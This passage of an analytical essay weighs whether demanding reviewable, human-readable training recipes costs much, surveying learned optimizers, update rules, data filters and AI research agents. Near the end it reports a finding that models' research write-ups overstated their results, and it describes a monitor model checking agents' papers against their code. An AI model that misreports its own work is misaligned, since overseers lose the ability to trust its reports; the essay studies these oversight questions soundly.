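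The filter has since lost its lead in at least one comparison. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), models trained on data the filter selected averaged 51.4 per cent, about the same as with a classifier trained on a language model's scores (51.3), while another filter, BETR, reached 53.8. BETR's lead over both is larger than the gain DataRater achieved on C4, so the choice of selector still matters, but this result doesn't show that a better selector has to be harder to interpret.

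FastText is somewhat open to inspection. A reviewer could list the words and word pairs that raise a document's score the most, and would probably notice if they all came from questions and answers. But the full list would be too long to read, and it wouldn't explain why that kind of text is good for a language model.

### Update rules that machines discovered

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and uses an update rule to improve its behavior based on that experience. Researchers have traditionally written these rules as equations. Most rules require the agent to predict something, such as how much reward it can expect from its current position, and the researcher decides what the prediction means.

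*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a network that learned the entire update rule, including what agents should predict. The network learned its own substitute for the usual prediction of future reward. Although the network was trained only on toy environments, agents that used it made some progress on Atari video games.

Five years later, a DeepMind team that included several of the same people published a much stronger version, DiscoRL, in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Each agent makes extra predictions that have no predefined meaning. A shared meta-network takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss that the agent is trained to reduce. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first update rule is useless. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment, and the team differentiates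 their performance through their training, much as DataRater does, to adjust the meta-network. New agents can then use the finished rule in environments that weren't used to train it.

The team discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, after adding two more varied sets of environments. Both beat or came close to the best existing rules on several benchmarks. They also worked in games neither had trained on, and for agents much larger than those used to discover them. The rules improved as the team increased the number, variety and complexity of the environments and the total experience. A paper by other researchers, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), also describes Disco103 as able to match or surpass human-designed rules on three sets of games.

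This is the best support so far for the objection's first premise, that learned recipes beat human-designed ones and that their lead grows with compute. In five years, learned rules went from modest results on Atari to leading the field, and they did so through scale. *GREMLIN* (2026), a follow-up with a far smaller budget, puts the experience used to discover Disco57 at about 34.2 billion steps, or 600 million in each of the 57 games. However, the tests were all games, where an agent can gather unlimited experience and the score is clear, so it's uncertain how much a discovered rule would improve language model training.

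DiscoRL is also very hard to review. DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, but nobody can follow the rule they encode. The team found that the extra predictions anticipate things such as large rewards and how varied the agent's later choices will be. This partly explains what information the rule uses, but not why it makes any particular update.

### Learned optimizers and Muon

Learned optimizers have had less success. Standard optimizers such as Adam are short formulas. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) replaced the formula with a small neural network that has no hyperparameters for the user to set. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) explains that one network in VeLO takes summary information about each block of weights and generates a second, tiny network, which computes the change to each weight in the block. VeLO's training tasks ranged from simple image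 networks to small language models.

On a benchmark of 83 tasks, Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO usually beat a well-known human-designed update rule, even when that rule had 1,000 trials of tuning on each task. On half the tasks, VeLO was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. VeLO would have been a clear example of the bitter lesson if those results had carried over to large models, but learned optimizers generally struggle with models much larger, and training runs much longer, than those they learned from. Training VeLO took 4,000 months of processor time. Four years after its release, the most common optimizers for language models are still variants of Adam.

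The strongest recent challenge to Adam came from people. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. Adam treats every weight separately, whereas Muon uses the fact that the weights of a layer form a matrix. It first averages recent gradients into a matrix *M*. Any matrix can be written as

*M* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* describe a set of directions and Σ lists how strong each direction is. Muon replaces *M* with *UV*ᵀ, which keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to 1. If the strengths were 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary step would go almost entirely in the first direction, while a Muon step gives all three the same influence. Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications.

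In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested Muon at NVIDIA on models of up to 72 billion parameters and on trillions of tokens. They matched the optimizers' step sizes to make the comparison fair. Muon consistently beat AdamW, the usual version of Adam. It also trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, at which AdamW got worse. SOAP, another human-designed optimizer, did slightly better than Muon but needs more memory.

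The Muon optimizer has spread quickly. *MuonAll* (2025) summarises an early large-scale use, the training of a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. PyTorch, the most popular software library for training neural networks, now includes Muon. But *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) finds that it usually makes fast progress early in training and slows down later.

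The record so far counts against the first premise for this part of the recipe, although it includes no direct comparison of Muon and VeLO, and a better learned optimizer may yet appear. Muon, a rule that people derived from linear algebra, has reached large-scale use. VeLO has not, despite taking thousands of months of processor time to train. Muon is also easy to review because it fits in a few lines and comes with a reason that a reviewer can test by measuring the strengths before and after a step.

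### Lion, a short program found by search

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimizer among short programs, partly because people can analyse a program more easily than a network. Each program was a list of simple statements built from 45 mathematical functions. The search began with AdamW and randomly inserted statements, deleted them or altered parts of them. It repeatedly picked two programs at random from a population of 1,000, copied the better one with a change, and dropped the oldest in the population.

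Each trial used a small model and took up to 20 minutes on one processor. The full search took about 3,000 processor-days, roughly a fortieth of VeLO's training time, though the chips may have differed. Many programs that did well on small models did badly on larger ones, so the team retested promising candidates on tasks 10 and then 100 times as large.

The raw programs were a mess. By the end of a typical search, about 70 per cent of their statements had no effect on the result, and software stripped these out. The researchers then simplified the winner by hand. They removed an arcsine and a step that limited the size of the gradient, and saw no loss of quality. What remained was Lion:

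direction = sign(0.9 × *m* + 0.1 × *g*)

new *m* = 0.99 × *m* + 0.01 × *g*

new weight = weight − learning rate × (direction + λ × weight)

Here *g* is the current gradient, *m* is a running average of past gradients, and λ controls a gentle pull on the weights towards zero. The sign function returns only +1 or −1, so apart from this pull, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, regardless of the size of its gradient.

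Lion improved image models more than language models. It raised one large model's accuracy on ImageNet, without task-specific training, from 85.7 to 88.3 per cent, and some image models needed only a fifth of the compute to reach a given accuracy. Lion made no difference to how well language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text, though their average benchmark scores rose a little. The evidence is mixed on whether Lion's advantage grows with model size. On text-generation tasks, its lead over the optimizer Adafactor was 1.0 point for the smallest of these models and 0.6 for the largest, but in smaller language experiments its speed-up grew with model size.

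A reviewer can follow Lion line by line, and Chen and colleagues later proposed a reason for its success. They suggest that the sign function adds noise, which stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. If that is right, models trained with Lion should do worse on their training data and better on new data, as one image model did. In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a separate evolutionary search also arrived at updates based on signs, which gives the design some independent support.

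Lion shows that search can produce a readable update rule with no measured loss from simplification. The search also relied a good deal on human work, including AdamW, its starting point. When the team tried more than 2 million random programs instead, the best was still clearly worse than AdamW.

### Turning a network into a formula

Researchers can try to replace a network found by search with a formula that behaves the same way. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) did this for part of a reinforcement learning rule, starting from PPO, a standard rule that people designed. PPO makes actions that turned out well more likely and actions that turned out badly less likely, but a penalty on large changes limits how far each probability can move in one update. Lu and colleagues had a small network learn a better penalty.

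The network depends only on the ratio *r* between an action's new probability and its old one, and on the advantage *A*, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The team trained the network for two days on one simulated robot, and the result, Learnt Policy Optimisation, beat PPO on other robots too.

With only two inputs, the researchers could plot the network's behavior as a map and look at it. They saw two main differences from PPO. For actions that turned out well, PPO stops encouraging an increase once the ratio passes a fixed limit, whereas the network lets the encouragement fade gradually. For actions that turned out badly, the network lowers the probability to a certain level and then pushes back against further cuts, so the agent keeps trying those actions now and then. The researchers wrote both features as a formula:

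penalty = max(0, *x* − *c* × tanh(*x*/*c*))

For good actions, *x* = (*r* − 1)*A* and *c* = 2. For bad ones, *x* = *A* log *r* and *c* = 0.6. The function tanh rises steadily at first and then levels off at 1, so the penalty is almost zero for small changes in probability and large for big ones.

A reviewer can use a calculator to work out how the formula changes an action's probability, but nobody could predict this from the weights of the network. For an action with an advantage of 1, the push to increase its probability falls to 42 per cent of its initial strength once the probability has tripled, and to 7 per cent once it is five times its old value. For an action with an advantage of −1, the formula cuts the probability to about 56 per cent of its old value and then counteracts any further decrease.

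Over ten runs in each environment, the formula matched the network and beat PPO in most of the simulated-robot tasks, with settings that the team had not retuned. The network's map also had a third feature, a set of sharp spikes, but adding them to the formula did not improve it, so Lu and colleagues concluded that the spikes were probably an accident of how the network was built. In this case, switching to a substitute that people can review lost almost none of the gain.

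However, the researchers had made the translation easier. They gave the network few inputs, partly because more would have made it harder to analyse, and they started it from PPO. A version that learned from scratch did much worse.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, tested how far this approach extends. They tried two ways of getting a readable version of several learned components. In the first, they used a program to search for a formula that reproduces the network's outputs. In the second, they gave a language model, o3-mini, a known human-designed rule and had it repeatedly propose new versions, each time giving it the results of its earlier attempts.

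| Learned component | Inputs | Formula fitted to the network | Rule written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty from Learnt Policy Optimisation | Two quantities, in several forms | About as good as the network | Worse on the training tasks, better on new ones |
| Simple optimizer | 8 | Poor | Better than the network |
| OPEN, an optimizer for reinforcement learning | About 20 | Failed | Failed |
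| OPEN with memory of earlier steps | 20 | Not tried | Better than the network on new tasks, but very close to Adam |
| The update rule from 2020 | 19 | Not tried | Not tried |

Converting a learned update rule into a readable formula sacrificed almost no performance when the rule had two inputs, but almost all of it when the rule had twenty. The program that searched for formulas couldn't handle so many variables well and settled on rules that barely responded to any of them. Goldie and colleagues didn't attempt a formula for networks with memory, because it would have had to handle more than 380 variables. Even where a fitted formula worked, it tended to contain many unexplained constants. They rated the language model's rules as easier to understand, since each came with an explanation in plain words.

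These results are the best evidence for the second premise. Goldie and colleagues conclude that a network is practically the only option for a learned rule that uses many inputs. DiscoRL is one of the hard cases because its rule also has memory. A developer that came to depend on such a rule might lose most of the gain under a review requirement.

But the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The researchers trained each component only once, and where the language model did well, it was helped by a learning rate tuned for each task. The failures also involved just one program and one language model from early 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Goldie and colleagues suggest ways to do better, such as giving a language model a fitted formula as its starting point. Their networks with many inputs weren't always worth preserving, either. The version of OPEN with memory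 had overfit its training games, and a readable rule that hardly differed from Adam did better on unfamiliar ones.

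## Recipes written by AI research agents

Reviewers could hardly evaluate a learned update rule that takes twenty inputs, but this matters for AI-driven research only if agents come to rely on such rules. The objection's third premise is that the gains from AI-driven research come mainly from parts of the recipe that nobody can make reviewable. Several teams have published recipes that agents wrote, often with enough detail to see where the improvement came from.

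### Programs that choose documents

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents decide which documents a model trains on, as DataRater does, but by writing ordinary programs. The agents had to pick about 14 million documents from ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents that NVIDIA had already filtered and reweighted. They had measurements for each document, including its length, topic and format, how varied its wording was, and how easily a small language model could predict its text.

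At each step of the search, a language model wrote a program to select documents, and the system trained a proxy model with 125 million parameters on a sample of them. It trained the proxy four times with different random seeds to reduce noise, and each run took about ten minutes. The language model then received the resulting score and wrote another program. Three language models each ran one 200-step search to minimize bits per byte on held-out ClimbMix documents and another 200-step search to maximize the score on CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks.

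The best program for bits per byte works like this:

1. Fill a third of the places with documents drawn at random.
2. For each remaining place, draw three more documents at random as candidates.
3. Give every candidate a score, using the formula below.
4. Subtract up to half of the average score for documents with the same topic and format, so that common kinds of document don't take too many places.
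5. Add a random number to each score and keep the best of the three candidates.

score = *d* + *p* × (*d* + 1)/2 − *l* − *c*

Here *d* measures how varied the wording is and *p* how predictable the text is, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The penalties *l* and *c* grow as the document's length and its number of characters per token, respectively, move away from typical values. Predictable text tends to be fluent, but a page that repeats one sentence is also very predictable. Such a page has a *d* close to −1, so the multiplier (*d* + 1)/2 is close to zero and the page gets almost no credit for being predictable.

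A reviewer can follow all of this, and can test the reason for the multiplier by training a proxy without it. It is less clear why the random share is a third and not a quarter. More strangely, the best program for CORE divides the collection into about 3,800 blocks by position in the files and favors documents from blocks that score well. That makes sense only if neighbouring documents have something in common, which a reviewer could check by shuffling them.

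The table compares the two programs against random sampling, the fastText filter from *DataComp-LM*, and a *RegMix* search over 24 topics. Lower bits per byte and higher CORE scores are better.

| Selection method | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B | CORE at 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.9484 | 0.8477 | 0.7806 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 | 0.261 |
| fastText filter | 0.9954 | 0.8886 | 0.8202 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 | 0.247 |
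| *RegMix* | 0.9550 | 0.8529 | 0.7848 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 | 0.257 |
| Agents' program for bits per byte | 0.9475 | 0.8473 | 0.7802 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 | 0.265 |
| Agents' program for CORE | 0.9529 | 0.8474 | 0.7791 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 | 0.273 |

Random sampling did almost as well as the agents' programs. At the smallest model size, the better program improved on random sampling by about 0.1 per cent in bits per byte. At 1.3 billion parameters, random sampling had the lowest (best) bits per byte of all, though the gap was within the noise. *RegMix* did worse than random sampling at all five sizes.

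However, the test favors random sampling, because the held-out documents also came from ClimbMix and a random sample resembles them more closely than any selection can. CORE doesn't have this bias. The agents' programs did better than random sampling on CORE at the largest size, but Meng and colleagues found that none of the gains on CORE were statistically significant.

"Random" is also misleading, because the sample came from ClimbMix, a dataset NVIDIA had already curated. According to the paper, switching to ClimbMix from an older dataset cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by 27 per cent. That curation may have left little for the agents to find. Their best program also differs little from random sampling. The noise in its last step is so large that a candidate one point ahead of both rivals is chosen only 58 per cent of the time.

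A developer that refused to use these programs would therefore lose very little, and could get most of their benefit from a simpler version. When Meng and colleagues limited the agent to two of the eight measurements, document length and variety of wording, its best program did as well as the best one that could use all eight.

### Specialist agents and their log

Agents that could edit the whole recipe found larger gains. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* describes 1,197 trials on three tasks. Each agent had a specialty, such as the optimizer or the schedule. It wrote a hypothesis, changed the code and submitted a trial. A program that the agent couldn't edit then measured the result.

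| Task | Trials | Starting recipe | Best recipe | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model that fits in 16 megabytes after ten minutes of training (bits per byte) | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 0.81% |
| Small language model on a fixed time budget (CORE) | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 38.7% |
| Time to train an image classifier to 96 per cent accuracy | 97 | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds | 4.59% |

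The improvement of 38.7 per cent came from a faster attention routine and more training text. An agent noticed that the network's mixture of short-range and long-range attention kept most layers from using a fast routine on the processor. It switched every layer to the same kind of attention, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text, raising the ratio of training tokens to parameters from 12 to 130. The faster routine alone could hardly have saved enough time for a tenfold increase, so the original recipe had probably left much of its time budget unused. Anyone could review this change, and a careful engineer might have made it in an afternoon.

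The image classifier became faster partly because an agent removed accuracy checks used only for logging. Agents also shortened the run, which took accuracy just below the limit, and then restored the accuracy by raising the learning rate faster at the start. In the 16-megabyte task, the improvement came from several small changes. One was an extra loss term that improved the score but made the model 2,056 bytes too large until a later trial freed up the space.

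All three final recipes are code that an engineer can read. For each trial, the system also logged a hypothesis, a summary of the code change, a score, a running time and any reason for failure. Of the 1,197 trials, 45 set a new best, 592 ran properly without improving anything, and the rest crashed or broke a limit. A reviewer who doubts a line of a final recipe can look up the trial that introduced it and compare the scores before and after.

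A log of earlier trials would help reviewers, and it also helped the agents search. In a control experiment of 200 trials, agents that could read the log found 16 improvements, while agents that saw only the current best score found three. The agents without the log kept exceeding the time limit because they could not tell how close the recipe already was to it.

The paper reports that the agents "combine and transfer known techniques" and that they proposed nothing as new as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Work on architecture accounted for about 13 per cent of trials, and most of those were variations on published ideas.

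Structure also helped in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, which compares agents that choose from a menu of options with agents that edit the training pipeline freely. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the menu agents averaged 41.1 per cent over three kinds of task, against 15.4 for the best free-form system. With a 4-billion-parameter model and a different agent, the scores were 53.8 and 40.8. The menu agents also had a tested pipeline and written guidance, among other advantages, so the gap can't be attributed to the menu alone. Still, an agent that has to state its choices in a standard form can compare them across trials, which is hard to do when every trial is new code.

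### A paper before every training run

In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to run agents they call automated alignment researchers. These agents design post-training recipes that make a model less prone to one bad habit, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents had to explain every recipe before they could try it. The study covered ten such habits in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

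Five agents worked on each habit for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read the literature and its colleagues' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it. The paper had to give the motivation, at least five references, the objective, the source of the data and the training settings. The system then froze the paper, so the agent couldn't adjust its reasons to fit the result. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in substance or if the paper left out anything needed to repeat the run. Once the monitor approved the method, the agent could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

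This resembles the demand for a reviewable recipe, except that an AI system does the checking. Chen and colleagues introduced the papers because the agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could inspect by rerunning them.

The team scored each method on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

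For all ten habits, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods the team selected for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the check on general ability was loose, and scores for following instructions fell for all ten habits, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check could rule out a collapse but not smaller changes.

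### The comparison with human researchers

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the habits. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas faithfully and scored them the same way. On all seven habits for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it.

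The contest was uneven, so this result supports the objection's first premise less strongly than it appears to. People submitted a written plan and never saw a result, whereas the agents could adjust their methods after every run. The agents' score for each habit is also the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, so it is probably partly luck. The geometric mean also put people at a disadvantage, because a plan that helped on three benchmarks but missed on a fourth scored zero, and nobody could revise it. For three of the seven habits, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison.

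It seems safer to conclude that agents can try far more ideas than people can. The agents cost about $4 an hour in computing, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their final scores, perhaps because they didn't need the help or because agents and people draw on the same literature.

The winning methods for deception support the second reading. The best human idea and the best agent idea both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false. The model learned to carry on when the statement was true and to correct it when it was false. According to the agent's paper, without the true examples the model might learn to contradict whatever it reads. A reviewer could test this by leaving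 out the true examples and checking whether the model starts to dispute that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

### Which parts of the recipes mattered

The agents mostly used standard methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 per cent used preference tuning. When the team accepted only proposals that another model judged surprising, the new methods scored as well as the usual ones or better. In a separate conversational audit, however, the surprising method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents therefore chose standard methods partly out of habit, and less familiar recipes may sometimes be worth using. Those recipes still had to come with a paper explaining them.

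Methods also became more complicated as a run went on. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the complexity of every method from 1, for a single standard training step, to 100, for many interacting stages. More complex methods scored higher, but mainly because they came later, when the agents had learned more. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. This suggests that the agents piled on parts that added little, and that a reviewer could often ask for a simpler version at no great loss. (A complicated method can still be easy to follow, and a simple one can contain a learned component, so the rating is only a rough guide to reviewability.)

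One experiment comes close to measuring *u*, the fraction of the total gain due to unreviewable parts. The team repeated the search on sycophancy while forbidding certain ingredients.

| What the agents could use | Share of the safety gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitation of worked answers, using existing public text | 6.0% |
| Imitation of worked answers, using any data they could make | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
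| Anything | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here trains the model to match the probabilities assigned by a copy of itself, which may, for instance, see the question without the user's opinion. The technique is already known, and it has a short formula and an obvious rationale. Adding it brought the agents to 71 per cent of the unrestricted result. The remaining 29 per cent came chiefly from activation steering, which shifts the signals inside the copy away from a direction associated with sycophancy, making it a better teacher.

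A steering direction is probably the least reviewable ingredient in these recipes, because it is a long list of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. If steering counted as unreviewable and everything else as reviewable, *u* would be about 0.3 for this habit, far below what the third premise requires. Even that may be too high, because a reviewer can test a steering direction by applying it and seeing whether the model flatters users less. These figures are rough because they come from one run of each version, on one habit and one small model.

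Rejecting the best method would also have sacrificed little performance in at least two cases. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the untrained model scored 8.7 on a conversational audit where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced the score to 2.5, and the winner reduced it to 2.1. For deception, the mid-ranked method did slightly better than the winner. A reviewer who rejected an opaque winner would often have had a more readable alternative of about the same quality, if the methods differed in readability at all.

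### A frontier model's post-training in 2,400 examples

Most of this evidence comes from models that are very small by current standards. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received initial fine-tuning with some alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method, and it had to improve all ten habits together.

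In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 datasets. The best one brought the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. That dataset had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public sources. By comparison, an open recipe called Tülu 3 used about 300,000 pairs of answers for preference tuning.

At a minute per example, one person could read the entire dataset in a working week, so it is easier to review than most human-made post-training data. But people who read every example may still not foresee how the model will generalise from them. The agent optimised its data for the same audit that produced the 65 per cent figure, so the true gap between its version and Anthropic's may be wider than seven points. The team didn't check whether the improvement would persist after further reinforcement learning on other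 tasks.

### Agents with a free hand

Most of these agents could submit only readable recipes. Meng and colleagues asked for programs, and Chen and colleagues required a paper. The results show that agents can make progress within those limits, but they don't show what agents would write without them.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom in *AI4AI-Bench*. Each of its ten tasks starts from a real research codebase with a working training algorithm, in areas from preference tuning to image generation. An agent has four hours on one processor to change anything except the evaluation. The team then runs the new code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scores the model on a test the agent couldn't run. A score of 0.1 matches the original algorithm, and 1.0 is the best value the measure allows.

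The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent made the recipe worse or produced no usable model. These scores somewhat understate the agents' ability, because the top of the scale is often unreachable. On one task, a perfect score would require predicting every token of ordinary text with certainty. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since.

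Chi and colleagues then used a language model to classify what each submission had changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 changed only the settings of the run, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through the loss, the update rule, the data or the kind of feedback, and averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the first group. The difference is partly due to stronger agents being more likely to attempt such changes. The share of submissions that made them was 8 per cent at the lowest setting for how long the agent reasons and 64 per cent at the highest.

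As agents improve, they go beyond adjusting settings and rewrite the learning procedure. This trend gives the objection some support, because that is where unfamiliar methods would appear, but the most successful rewrites so far have been easy to explain. In one task, the original recipe used reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve board puzzles, and the model solved 17 per cent of them. Several agents generated boards, worked out the best move at each step and trained the model to copy those moves. Their models solved every board in the test. In another task, an agent reduced the damage from deleting part of a network's weights by training the smaller network to imitate the original.

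In a third task, agents had to combine 72 versions of an image model by averaging their weights. One agent tried both a learned component and a readable rule. When it learned the 72 proportions by gradient descent, the combined model classified 70.20 per cent of test images correctly. A well-known rule that adds one model at a time and keeps it only if accuracy improves did just as well, at 70.25 per cent. However, the benchmark accepts only code, not trained weights, so an agent that wanted something like DiscoRL would have had to train it from scratch within the twelve hours.

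### Inventing a method

Agents have done worse when the task requires a new idea. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. It reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

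Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents six days and a large computing budget to work on the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and those authors rejected both pieces of work.

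These failures are evidence against the third premise as a description of 2026, because an agent that struggles to invent a good method is unlikely to invent a good one that nobody can understand. They are weaker evidence about 2027, because AI systems have recently found mathematical proofs that people had failed to find for decades, and it would be rash to assume that they will keep struggling to invent good training methods.

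Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results, so people who review recipes may be reading a clear and confident explanation that is false. Chen and colleagues' frozen papers prevent an agent from inventing reasons after the fact, and their monitor confirms that the code matches the description. Neither step establishes that the method works for the reason given, so somebody still has to run the test that the reason suggests.

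### Faster progress inside the laboratories

The published experiments may not include the most important recipes, because the companies with the best agents keep their training methods secret. In November 2026, signs appeared that progress at two of these companies had sped up a great deal.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the data for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

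The curve doesn't show what caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president had described one of the company's spring models in similar terms. If this is right, AI-written recipes contributed little to the acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who instead thinks that much of the faster progress in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, and better recipes are one way to do that.

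Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Loss curves therefore leave out much of post-training, where agents have produced some of their best published recipes.

METR had more access at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. This estimate is the strongest evidence that AI-driven research already brings large gains. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help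 other developers speed up.

Outsiders disagree about the cause. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI is speeding up research but notes that the effect might come from help with coding, better performance at the research itself, or something else. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic may have reached the same stage a year later. Coding agents weren't yet good enough for anyone to credit them with the first doubling. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's figures and found that they also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by a more moderate acceleration.

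Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, in an interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, which seems to contradict the earlier account.

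None of these publications describes what form the gains take. The loss curves would look the same whether agents had written faster code, chosen better data or trained an unreadable network to update the weights. Google DeepMind comes closest to giving a cause, but it points to compute and organisation, which a review requirement would not forbid. The evidence from inside the laboratories therefore bears on how large the total gain might be, but has almost no bearing on *u*.

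A laboratory could measure and publish *u* without revealing its recipe. It would retrain a small model with the learned components replaced by simple rules and the unexplained settings returned to their old values, then publish only the fraction of the improvement that disappeared.

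## What a readability requirement costs

Even if a laboratory published *u*, outsiders still couldn't work out the cost of review, because that also depends on how well reviewable substitutes perform. A direct comparison of two recipes would account for both:

forfeited share = 1 − (gain from the best reviewable recipe ÷ gain from the best unrestricted recipe)

Both gains are improvements over the best hand-structured recipe, and both searches get the same total compute for all trials, checks and the final training run. "Best" here means the best recipe a search actually finds with that compute. The share can therefore be negative, since a search limited to readable recipes has fewer options to explore and may find a better one. This is partly why RandAugment, with its two settings, beat the far more elaborate AutoAugment on a large network.

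### A worse model, a longer search and a wait

The most obvious effect of a readability requirement is a worse final model. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute (the numbers here are invented). An unrestricted search finds a recipe that gets 1.5 times as much from each unit as the best hand-structured recipe, so a full run is equivalent to 150 units with the hand-structured recipe. The best recipe that people can review gets 1.4 times as much, equivalent to 140 units. Ignoring the compute used by the search, the gains are 50 and 40 units, so the developer forfeits 20 per cent of the possible gain. If the developer measured the gain by the reduction in the model's loss instead, the forfeited share would be about 17 per cent, because loss falls roughly with the logarithm of compute over such a small range.

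A requirement can also make the search longer. Suppose the reviewable recipe is as good as the unrestricted one but takes twice as much searching to find. If the two searches use 1 unit and 2 units, the developer has 99 or 98 units left for the final run. These are worth 148.5 and 147 old units, so the forfeited share is 1 − 47/48.5, or 3 per cent. If the searches use 10 and 20 units, the gains shrink to 35 and 20, and the share rises to 43 per cent. A longer search therefore matters only if searching takes up a good part of the budget. The *Olmix* search for a data mixture uses little compute, so doubling it would make no real difference, but agents that rewrite whole recipes may need a lot more.

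*Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, 2026) gives a real example of this second drawback. Thoma trained systems that combine a neural network with written rules that people can read. These systems typically got close to 100 per cent of answers right, but an ordinary neural network did about as well with much less compute. Thoma treats the additional compute and training time as a trade-off for interpretability.

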